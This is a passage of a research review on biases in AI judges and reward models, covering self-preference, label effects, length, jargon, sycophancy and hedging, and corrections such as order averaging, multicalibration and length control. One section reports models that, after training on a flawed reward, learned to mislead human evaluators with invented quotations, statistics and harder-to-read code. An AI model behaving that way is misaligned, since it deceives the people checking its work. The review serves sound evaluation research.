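The results for news summaries challenge the early evidence. On the same kind of material that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favored other models' inferior summaries more than their own. But these comparisons depend on GPT-5's judgments of which summaries were inferior, and two summaries can both lose to a third without being equally bad. If the judge's own summary was often the worse of the two, preferring the other one was reasonable.

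This matters less for questions with a correct answer. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where the other model made the same mistake as the judge, and the results were consistent, though less precise. The self-preference that remains in these cases can't come from a difference in the final answer. It could still come from recognition or familiarity, because a judge's own explanation of a mistake is likely to be more predictable to it than another model's.

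The correction may also remove too much. If judges overrate any familiar text, as Wataoka and colleagues propose, they will also overrate some of the other models' wrong answers, and the subtraction will count this as ordinary difficulty with the question. The 89.6% that it removes is still a problem, since the judge preferred a wrong answer in those cases, though not because it had written that answer.

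The distinction helps explain conflicting results about written reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that judges preferred their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before the verdict. For Qwen2.5-32B on MATH500, the rate fell from 71% to 56%. Roytburg and colleagues compared how judges treated their own wrong answers with how they treated other models' wrong answers, and found no consistent benefit from reasoning. For the Qwen models, self-preference tended to rise. Reasoning may help a judge detect mistakes in general without making it fairer toward other models' answers.

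None of these judges is from 2026, and all the open ones except DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Scout have at most 72 billion parameters. Extending the trend with size to current models would be risky, since position bias showed the opposite trend.

### Telling the judge who wrote an answer

Chae, Kim and colleagues included newer judges in an August 2026 experiment, reported in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. To avoid differences in writing style, they had the models select ideas rather than write anything. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each selected the 20 ideas they considered most useful from a list of 200 one-sentence story ideas. Each model did this 30 times. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other criteria.

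When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. Chae and colleagues statistically adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, effectively zero.

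With those two judges included, it was 0.18 points. A different analysis of all ten found no significant self-preference but considerable variation between judges, so an average near zero doesn't show that each judge is fair.

Chae and colleagues see this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because models tend to repeat their own selections and should find them familiar. A simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection half the time, compared with 10% by chance. But the sentences were the same for every model, and a model can tend to choose similar ideas without finding a text's wording predictable, so the experiment is probably weak evidence about perplexity.

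In the second part, they told the judge, sometimes falsely, who had made each selection. For each judge, they formed 40 pairs, each containing one of the judge's own selections and one by another model that the judge had scored almost equally. A selection could appear in more than one pair. The prompt described each selection as "your own selection" in some runs and as the work of "another language model" in others.

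Selections scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label. Who had actually made the selection had no detectable effect. The pairs had originally differed by at most 0.25 points, so this shift could easily decide which selection scored higher. The label gave the judge no useful information about quality, since the judge could read all 20 sentences either way.

The next table shows how each judge's average score changed from the score it had given without a label.

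| Judge | Label: "your own selection" | Label: "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

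All ten judges gave selections higher scores with the "own" label than with the other label. Claude Opus 4.7 raised the scores of selections with its own label and left the others about the same, while GPT-5.5 only lowered the scores of selections with the other label. Six judges did both.

Panickssery and colleagues had tried a similar test in 2024, with less consistent results. When they swapped the labels on XSUM summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary that now had their label. The team found no clear effect on CNN/DailyMail summaries or in Llama 2.

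Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with 90 research proposals that the ten models had written and another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. The label therefore doesn't make judges more generous on every criterion. The judges may associate their own ideas with originality but also with being harder to carry out, though the experiment didn't test this.

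Most judges aren't told who wrote an answer, so the effect won't matter in an ordinary benchmark. It could matter when a model drafts an answer and then reviews it in the same conversation, where the prompt shows that the model wrote it. The model may then score the draft higher than it would score the same text from an unknown source.

A famous model's name seems to influence current judges less than the words "your own". In one of the CALM tests, Lukassen and colleagues replaced "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" with model names. They gave the worse answer a strong model's name, such as GPT-5.6, and the better answer a weak model's name, such as Llama-2-7B. The names biased three of the eight decision models but none of the language-model judges from 2026. The CALM prompt's instruction to ignore the assistants' names may have helped.

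## Where do these preferences come from, and does training strengthen them?

Developers train reward models, and many of the language models used as judges, on people's choices between answers. A judge might therefore have learned its preference for long or neatly formatted answers from people. If so, people should show the same preference about as strongly.

### Do people also favor longer answers?

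*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 models on questions about health, finance and local culture in ten Indian languages. Three native speakers and GPT-4 judged each of 21,690 pairs of answers. Both the people and GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 chose the longer one about 60% of the time, and the people did so slightly more often. The preference weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words, perhaps because the longest answers contained gibberish.

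The answers were unedited, so the longer ones may simply have been better. But the result suggests that GPT-4 did not add a preference for length that people lack. GPT-4 and people differed much more over bad answers. When the human annotators had found invented content in both answers, GPT-4 still picked a winner in 87% of cases and people in 53%. After reading some of these cases, Watts and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was more easily misled than people by confidently stated inventions.

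A more recent comparison suggests instead that a model judge favors length more than people do. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) introduces a large dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions. GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice in 419 test pairs, and in 248 of them it chose the lengthy answer where people had chosen the concise one. Even if people chose the longer answer in all 171 other disagreements, GPT-4o chose it in 77 more pairs than they did. *AudioJudge* (2025) similarly reports that every model it tested as a judge of spoken answers leaned toward the longer response on pairs rated as ties.

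So people sometimes favor longer answers as much as a judge does and sometimes less, depending on the raters, the judge and the material. GPT-4o is also an old judge, and in the audit by Norman and colleagues, length had little relation to its verdicts or those of the 20 other judges. To find out whether people and models respond to length itself, both have to judge edited answers.

### Five features that people and models weigh differently

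Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran such a test for five features:

- Length: more words for the same content
- Structure: lists instead of running prose
- Jargon: technical terms that the reader doesn't need
- Sycophancy: excessive agreement with the user
- Vagueness: many broad statements instead of a few specific ones

The test uses 100 questions for each feature. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to strengthen the feature, and then rewrote the result to remove it. In the example for jargon, the first rewrite turns a sentence about healthy blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". The test compares the two rewrites because a judge comparing a rewrite with the original answer could react to some general trait of GPT-4o's rewriting.

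Four reward models and three language-model judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose between the versions. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human preference. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs on average. They disagreed in 12.6% of pairs for structure but in more than 50% for jargon and vagueness.

People liked structure about as much as the reward models did, which chose the structured version 89.5% of the time. This is better evidence about human readers than Soumik's formatting test, in which two people had no clear preference, so judges may share their preference for lists with people. The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, but people chose it in only 33.7%. The reward models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs and people in 20.9%, so the reward models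 had no overall preference for jargon but didn't share people's dislike of it.

The human results on length seem to conflict with those from PARIKSHA, but the longer answers in PARIKSHA weren't deliberately lengthened and could contain more information. Here, GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else. People apparently dislike extra length when it doesn't add what they usually like about longer answers, perhaps more information.

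The raters often disagreed with each other too. The published agreement rates imply that all three made the same choice in only about a sixth of the usable length pairs. This noise inflates the 39.4% disagreement rate, because even a reward model that had learned human preferences perfectly would often disagree with a two-to-one majority. But noise would also pull the human choices toward an even split, so it can't explain why people chose the longer version so rarely. The difference between 60.1% and 33.7% is therefore more reliable evidence than the disagreement rate.

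The result for vagueness is weaker because the researchers were the human raters. They had chosen technical questions because they considered vague answers to them clearly flawed, so they weren't neutral readers.

The language-model judges differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about half for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. A reward model and a language-model judge can have different biases on the same answers, so a developer can't assume that test results for one apply to the other.

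### Traces in the training data

All four reward models learned from the same preference dataset, Skywork. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs to see whether features such as lists and jargon were more common in the preferred answers. When only one answer in a pair used a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. A reward model that learned to reward lists would therefore predict these labels better than one that ignored lists, even if the lists had no value.

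Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models exaggerate such patterns. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between a feature and the preferred answer was +0.36 for the reward model they analyzed and −0.12 for people.

This shows that the reward models and people weigh the features differently, but it is weak evidence that training exaggerates the preferences in the data. The preference for structure grows from 65.5% in the training data to 89.5% in the reward models' choices, but people judging the same rewritten pairs favored structure about as strongly. Both preferences are probably stronger than the one in the training data because the rewritten pairs differ in little besides structure. For jargon, the reward models' preference was weaker than the one in the data.

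Changing the training data gives better evidence about causes. Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. The label stayed the same, so each new example trained the reward model to score the answer with the feature lower. They trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these examples per feature, mixing in some ordinary pairs in two cases.

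The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in how often the reward models chose the version with the feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
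| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

A few hundred examples changed what the reward models preferred, so the training data clearly matters. But the models clearly moved closer to human preferences only for vagueness and jargon. They also chose the longer version less often, as people do, but their agreement with people on individual pairs hardly improved. They may have learned to penalize length in general without learning which longer answers people dislike. The models had not favored structure or sycophancy more than people did, and the extra training may have made them favor these features less than people do. Their average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed, so it would not have revealed these shifts.

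### Newer reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (March 2026) tested four recent reward models near the top of a current ranking and an older one built on the small language model DeBERTa. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B generated a correct answer and a wrong one of about the same length (171 and 184 words on average). It then expanded the correct answer to an average of 477 words.

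The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one. It does not compare the concise and verbose answers with each other.

| Reward model | Correct answer is concise | Correct answer is verbose | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
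| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa could not tell right from wrong when the answers were equally long, so its 83.7% must come almost entirely from a preference for the longer answer. If the wrong answer had been longer, the same preference would probably have made DeBERTa wrong most of the time. The four newer models show the opposite pattern, much like the 2026 judges in the CALM rerun. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers selected to remove the preference for length, and which apparently overcorrected.

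Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly weak model, may also have introduced mistakes when it expanded the solutions, which could explain part of the drop. But the newer models all judged the same answers, and the drop ranged from 7.5 to 25 points, so they also differ in how they react to verbosity.

The newer models can penalize a wordy solution to a mathematics problem and still give long answers higher rewards overall. On RewardBench2, a benchmark of varied requests, the correlations between their rewards and answer length ranged from 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. These correlations pool answers to different prompts, so they may arise partly because certain requests produce answers that are both long and good. When Fein and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt in another dataset, the average strength of the correlation across the five models was only 0.10.

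Hedges affected the reward models more uniformly. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to correct answers and compared them with plainly stated wrong ones. The hedge lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points, ranging from 9.4 for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, each of the four newer models scored the plain version of a correct answer above the hedged one more than 99% of the time. This held even on questions where the model had ranked a wrong answer first, so the penalty did not depend on whether the model could answer the question. Training on these scores would discourage hedging, as would training on the judges' verdicts.

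The reward models also tended to side with the user. Fein and colleagues selected questions that a reward model got right and added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The reward model then preferred the suggested answer between 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and 63% (DeBERTa) of the time. AllenAI-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, did so 58% of the time.

The order of the options listed in a question can affect a reward model's scores, even though it scores one answer at a time. The newer models were more accurate when the correct option came first than when it came last, while DeBERTa favored the last option. The reward also depended slightly on how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models, which fits the evidence that judges favor familiar text.

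### What happens when a model is trained on a flawed score

A judge's bias does limited damage while the answers stay the same. It matters more once someone uses the scores to train a model or to choose among its answers, because the model can then gain by raising the cue as well as by raising quality. Suppose a score has two parts:

score = quality + *b* × cue

A developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If quality and the cue vary independently and follow normal distributions, the average gain in score divides in proportion to their variances:

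share of the gain due to quality = variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + *b*² × variance of cue)

If the cue accounts for a fifth of the variance in scores, a fifth of the gain in score comes from the cue rather than from better answers. This share is larger on hard tasks. When a model can't solve a problem, its answers are all about equally bad, so most of the variance comes from the cue even when *b* is small. Training can increase the cue more than selection can, because each update can move the model toward answers with more of the cue than it had produced before.

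Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score highly with a reward model that imitates human ratings. They tested two small models before and after this training. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs for difficult coding problems.

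For the reading questions, the researchers tried one reward model trained on human ratings of such arguments and another trained on the public's votes in Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the coding problems. In a pilot, they noticed that people checked programs with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63).

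After training, evaluators approved the output 6.0 to 14.3 points more often, but correctness barely improved. The table shows how the evaluators' mistakes changed. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before | Evaluators' error rate, after | Wrong output accepted, before | Wrong output accepted, after |
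|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, evaluators accepted wrong output 24.1 percentage points more often on the reading task with the first reward model and 18.3 points more often on programming. Their error rate of 58.5% was worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. They used the full time on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original ones, so they weren't careless.

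Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This comparison is the best evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

Training on a flawed score doesn't always make a model's writing more polished, because the model learns whatever features the score rewards. On the reading task, the models' arguments became more consistent and cited invented evidence that looked more convincing, including fake quotations and statistics. Their programs became less legible, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, which makes sense because the reward depended only on easy tests. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own tests, and the wrong programs often passed those too.

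The experiment was limited to two models of about 7 billion parameters, both now old. Evaluators had ten minutes for a program and three minutes for a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, which is too long to read in that time. More time might have helped them. However, Zhu and colleagues more recently found that raters caught fewer of a model's errors after the model had preference training, which is consistent with the experiment's result.

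### Picking the best of several answers

A judge's scores can correlate strongly with the quality of answers even if they don't identify the best of several answers to the same prompt, so a high correlation doesn't show that the judge is safe to use for training or selection. Suppose three answers to an easy prompt deserve 8, 8 and 9, and three answers to a hard prompt deserve 2, 2 and 3. A judge that gives every answer to the easy prompt an 8 and every answer to the hard prompt a 3 has a correlation of 0.99 with quality, but its scores don't show which answer to either prompt is best.

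Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a milder version of this problem. He had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100, one answer at a time. All four came from large Llama models, so none was obviously bad. He compared GPT-5's scores with reference scores supplied with the data and measured how much of the possible improvement GPT-5's choices achieved:

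recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) ÷ (quality of the best answer − quality of a random choice)

The overall correlation was a moderate 0.47, but recovery was only 21.0%. GPT-5 picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% by chance.

Most of the variance, 74% for GPT-5's scores and 81% for the reference scores, was between prompts. Both sets of scores were often higher for the same prompts, which raises the correlation but doesn't help choose between answers to the same prompt. When Landesberg compared only answers to the same prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs, so a random tie-break often decided the choice.

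The choice of test answers can hide this weakness. The data also included a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt. Adding it raised the correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the four serious answers. Testing a judge on a mix of good and terrible answers may therefore make it look better than it will be in practice, where most candidates are similar.

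Pairwise judging recovered some of the lost information. On 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 declared a tie in only 3.9% of direct comparisons, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The pairs included 500 easy ones, which raised both recovery figures. GPT-5 could therefore detect differences between answers to which it had given the same single score. But the improvement wasn't reliable with four answers. In a stricter test, where the judge compared every answer with every other, pairwise judging did worse than single scores for both GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini.

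On a sample of 500 prompts, recovery by other judges was 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B, 47.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 69.4% for GPT-5.2. The reference scores are only a stand-in for quality, so GPT-5.2's higher recovery could mean that it judges better or that its preferences are closer to whatever produced those scores.

Landesberg studied single choices by a fixed judge and did not train any models. In training, random tie-breaks favor no kind of answer, so their errors should slow learning but mostly cancel out over many updates. A consistent preference for a surface cue would instead push each update in the same direction. A judge with low recovery and no bias might therefore do less harm in training than a more accurate judge that always gives a little extra credit for a confident tone.

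## Which corrections work?

Developers who train their own judge can fix its training data, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for reward models. Most evaluators use a judge that someone else trained, so they can only change the prompt or adjust the verdicts afterward. Some of these corrections remove a bias by arithmetic. Others depend on human labels or on an assumption about quality, and several are supported only by test results.

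### Asking in both orders

Position bias has the surest correction. The evaluator sends each pair in both orders and averages the results. Let *f*(A, B) be the probability that the judge gives to A when A comes first, and *f*(B, A) the probability that it gives to B when B comes first. The corrected probability is:

P(A is better) = ½ × [*f*(A, B) + 1 − *f*(B, A)]

Suppose the judge gives A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when A comes second. The average is 60%, and relabeling or reordering the answers can't change it. This holds however strong the order bias is, and the evaluator doesn't need to know which answer is right. But averaging removes only the effect of order, so a judge that penalizes padding will still do so in both orders.

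The second request doubles the cost, which may not be worthwhile for the language-model judges of 2026, since they showed little position bias in the CALM rerun. Decision models need the second request more, and two requests to a decision model usually cost far less than one to a language-model judge.

A benchmark that needs only an overall win rate can show the judge each pair of answers once, in random order, instead of in both orders. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that AlpacaEval does this. It has GPT-4 Turbo compare each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Each model's answer comes first about half the time, so position bias mostly cancels out of the average, though it can still decide individual verdicts.

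When a judge returns only a verdict, with no probability to average, evaluators often declare a tie if swapping the answers changes the verdict. Soumik found that this rule lowered the accuracy of all five judges on 200 LLMBar pairs by 1.5 to 11.1 points, with the largest drop for GPT-4o, from 73.4% to 62.3%. But every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so a tie always counts as an error. On pairs where the order decides the verdict, a judge that sees only one order is right half the time on average. If GPT-4o changed its verdict on 22% of the pairs, the tie rule alone would lower its accuracy by 11 points. The drop therefore doesn't show that judging both orders made GPT-4o's judgment worse.

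### Correcting a judge with human labels

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) presents CaLLM, a method that corrects many biases at once but needs human labels. A judge is calibrated if people prefer the first answer 70% of the time when the judge gives it a 70% chance of being better, and likewise for other probabilities. A judge can be calibrated overall but not within groups. When it gives the first answer a 70% chance, people might prefer that answer 85% of the time if it is the shorter one and only 55% of the time if it is the longer one. CaLLM uses human choices to adjust the judge's probabilities until they are approximately right in every group it can detect, a property called multicalibration. It detects groups using the judge's probability and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content and style of the two answers.

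An evaluator can also name a group of answer pairs, such as those in which the first answer is longer. The paper proves an upper limit on the bias remaining in a named group, although the limit is looser for rare groups. For a bias that nobody has named, the guarantee depends on whether the embeddings contain information about the affected group or about the judge's errors in it.

Suppose a judge gives every first answer a 50% chance of being preferred. People always prefer the first answer in one fifth of the pairs and prefer it in 37.5% of the rest. The judge is calibrated overall, because 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 37.5% = 50%. If the embeddings can't distinguish that fifth from the other pairs, CaLLM corrects nothing, although the judge underestimates the first answer's chance by 50 points there.

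The experiments used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, as the judge on five datasets of human preferences. CaLLM reduced the median calibration error by about 64% in groups defined by position, 60% in groups defined by length and 46% in groups defined by whether a model from the judge's own family wrote an answer. Four earlier corrections, including order averaging and length control, reduced the error by at most 36%, 22% and 31% in the same groups. CaLLM also raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 points.

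The comparison somewhat favors CaLLM, because it was the only one of these methods that learned from human labels. However, it also did better than simpler calibration methods that had access to those labels. Order averaging removes position bias by construction, but it did not remove the error in the position groups, because the measure counts every error in the judge's confidence within a group. A judge that is overconfident in both orders therefore still scores badly.

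CaLLM treats the human choice as the right answer. If the labelers liked long answers for poor reasons, the corrected judge will learn to predict that preference. Real outcomes could replace these labels, but only where someone eventually observes them.

### Predicting the verdict at equal length

The length control that Dubois and colleagues added to AlpacaEval needs no human labels. It fits a regression to the judge's verdicts and then predicts what they would have been if both answers had the same length. With a fixed baseline model, the regression is:

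P(model wins) = logistic(*θ* + *φ* × tanh(*d* ÷ *σ*) + *ψ* × *γ*)

The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*z*)), turns any number *z* into a probability. *θ* is the model's general advantage over the baseline, *d* is the length difference, *σ* is the standard deviation of that difference, and *φ* is the effect of length on the verdict. Because tanh flattens out, a few extra sentences matter more when two answers are similar in length than when they already differ greatly. The last term accounts for how difficult each prompt is (*γ*) and how much that difficulty affects each model (*ψ*). The corrected win rate is the average prediction over all prompts with the length term removed.

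Suppose *θ* is −0.4, *φ* is 1.2, the last term is zero, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 1.2 × tanh(1) = 0.91, and the predicted win rate is logistic(0.51), or 63%. Without the length term, the predicted win rate is logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the model appeared better than the baseline only because its answer was longer.

Dubois and colleagues tested the method by asking models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. The table shows some of the resulting win rates.

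| Model | Uncorrected, concise | Uncorrected, detailed | Corrected, concise | Corrected, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 22.0% |

The correction nearly eliminated the advantage of writing more for Mixtral and greatly reduced it for GPT-4 Turbo. It had much less effect on the other three. Claude 2.1 still gained 12.1 points from detailed answers, down from 15.2, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain rose slightly, from 5.4 to 6.2 points. Perhaps the detailed answers were better in ways the length term didn't capture. The corrected ranking of models also matched Chatbot Arena more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94. With only 38 models, though, the improvement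 was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.07).

The method assumes that an answer's length is unrelated to its quality. If a model's longer answers win because they contain more correct and useful information, the regression attributes those wins to length and removes the advantage. It would also give a single *φ* to a judge that rewards new information and penalizes repetition, since both make an answer longer.

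Someone could exploit this assumption. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only strong answers about as long as the baseline's. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, as expected for such poor output. But the regression attributed the losses to short length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. A penalty on large values of *φ* reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

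Length control and CaLLM can also have opposite effects on a judge. If people choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, CaLLM is meant to make the judge's probabilities reflect that, while length control is meant to remove the effect. Which one is right depends on whether the judge should measure human preference or something that length shouldn't influence.

### Changing the prompt

Telling a judge to ignore a cue is easy but may not work. In the CALM rerun by Lukassen and colleagues, all eight decision models had position bias and the five language-model judges from 2026 penalized padding, despite instructions to ignore order and length.

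Soumik compared nine prompting and voting strategies on the five judges from the length and formatting tests:

- a minimal prompt, as the baseline
- both orders, with a tie if they disagree
- a majority vote over three requests to the same judge
- a vote among judges from different model families
- a rubric with five criteria, each scored from 1 to 5
- step-by-step reasoning before the verdict
- a reference answer
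- a "combined budget" strategy, which puts the rubric and the reasoning into one prompt and sends it in both orders
- a fuller combination

The main analysis compares four of these corrections (both orders, the rubric, reasoning, and the budget combination) with the baseline for each of five judges, making 20 comparisons. The table shows agreement with human labels on 400 MT-Bench pairs, where people could declare a tie, and accuracy on the LLMBar pairs.

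| Judge | MT-Bench, baseline | MT-Bench, reasoning | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, baseline | LLMBar, reasoning | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
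| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

On MT-Bench, five of the 20 gains looked significant when tested separately. But 20 tests at the usual 5% level would average about one false positive even if no strategy worked. After a correction for multiple tests, only two gains remained significant: the combined strategy for Claude Sonnet 4 (11.5 points) and for Gemini 2.5 Flash (7.5 points). In a second analysis, a regression, Claude's gain from reasoning also remained significant. With 400 pairs, the study could easily have missed real improvements of less than 4 or 5 points.

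A judge can agree more with people without becoming less biased. Under the combined strategy, Claude's style score in favor of markdown rose slightly, from +0.68 to +0.73. Its score for expanded answers rose from −0.12 to +0.14, and GPT-4o's rose from −0.04 to +0.28. Four of the five judges favored expanded answers more under this strategy than at baseline. Part of Claude's gain in agreement may come from declaring fewer ties, which fell from 24% of MT-Bench pairs with the minimal prompt to 12% with the combined one. Reasoning alone reduced the preference for markdown, from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude and from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

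An evaluator can run all but one of these prompts without knowing the right answers; the exception includes a reference answer. But the best strategy differed between judges and between the two benchmarks, so the evaluator needs at least a small set of labeled pairs to choose well.

### Adding more judges

Taking a majority vote among several judges improves accuracy if the judges make independent errors. Three such judges that are each right 70% of the time would produce a correct majority in 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of cases. If all three err on the same pairs, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and adding more judges of the same kind doesn't help.

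In their July 2026 audit, Yang and colleagues used a model that covers the range between these extremes. Each pair has its own probability *q* that a vote on it will be correct. Across pairs, *q* follows a beta distribution with mean *p*, the accuracy of a single judge, and parameters *p* × *s* and (1 − *p*) × *s*, where *s* = 1 ÷ *ρ* − 1 and *ρ* is the error correlation. This correlation is near 0 when all pairs are about equally hard for the judges, and near 1 when judges almost always get some pairs right and almost always get the others wrong. A majority of three votes on a pair is correct with probability 3*q*² − 2*q*³, and averaging this over all pairs gives the majority's accuracy.

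For judges with 70% accuracy, the formula gives these results:

| Error correlation *ρ* | Accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% |
| 0.2 | 74.5% |
| 0.7 | 70.4% |
| 0.95 | 70.0% |

The measured correlations are near the bottom of this table. On LLMBar, repeated votes by one judge had a correlation of 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Predictions of such panels' accuracy were off by a median of 7.8 points when they assumed independent errors, and by 0.8 points when they used the model with *ρ*. Yang and colleagues estimated *ρ* from the same votes, so a fairly close fit is unsurprising.

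Errors should be highly correlated when one model votes several times, but panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) also found correlated errors across model families and even across two kinds of judge. It compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity Decider, with three LLMs, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each judge graded answers on the separate criteria of a rubric, using nine human-labeled datasets.

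They then took each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets with graded scales, 84 errors per model. On Jev's errors, the three language-model judges gave Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The expected rates account for how often each judge gives that wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and label. No panel was significantly more accurate than its best member.

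In some of these errors, the judges may all have chosen a defensible answer that differed from the label. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on items rated by several people, 62 were on items that divided the raters. Even so, a panel would be no better at predicting the labels, and the judges' errors also overlapped on some items where the raters were unanimous.

A panel can still cancel biases that differ between its members. If each judge slightly favors its own answers, a varied panel will dilute that preference. It will not remove a bias that the judges share, such as the 2026 judges' penalty for padding.

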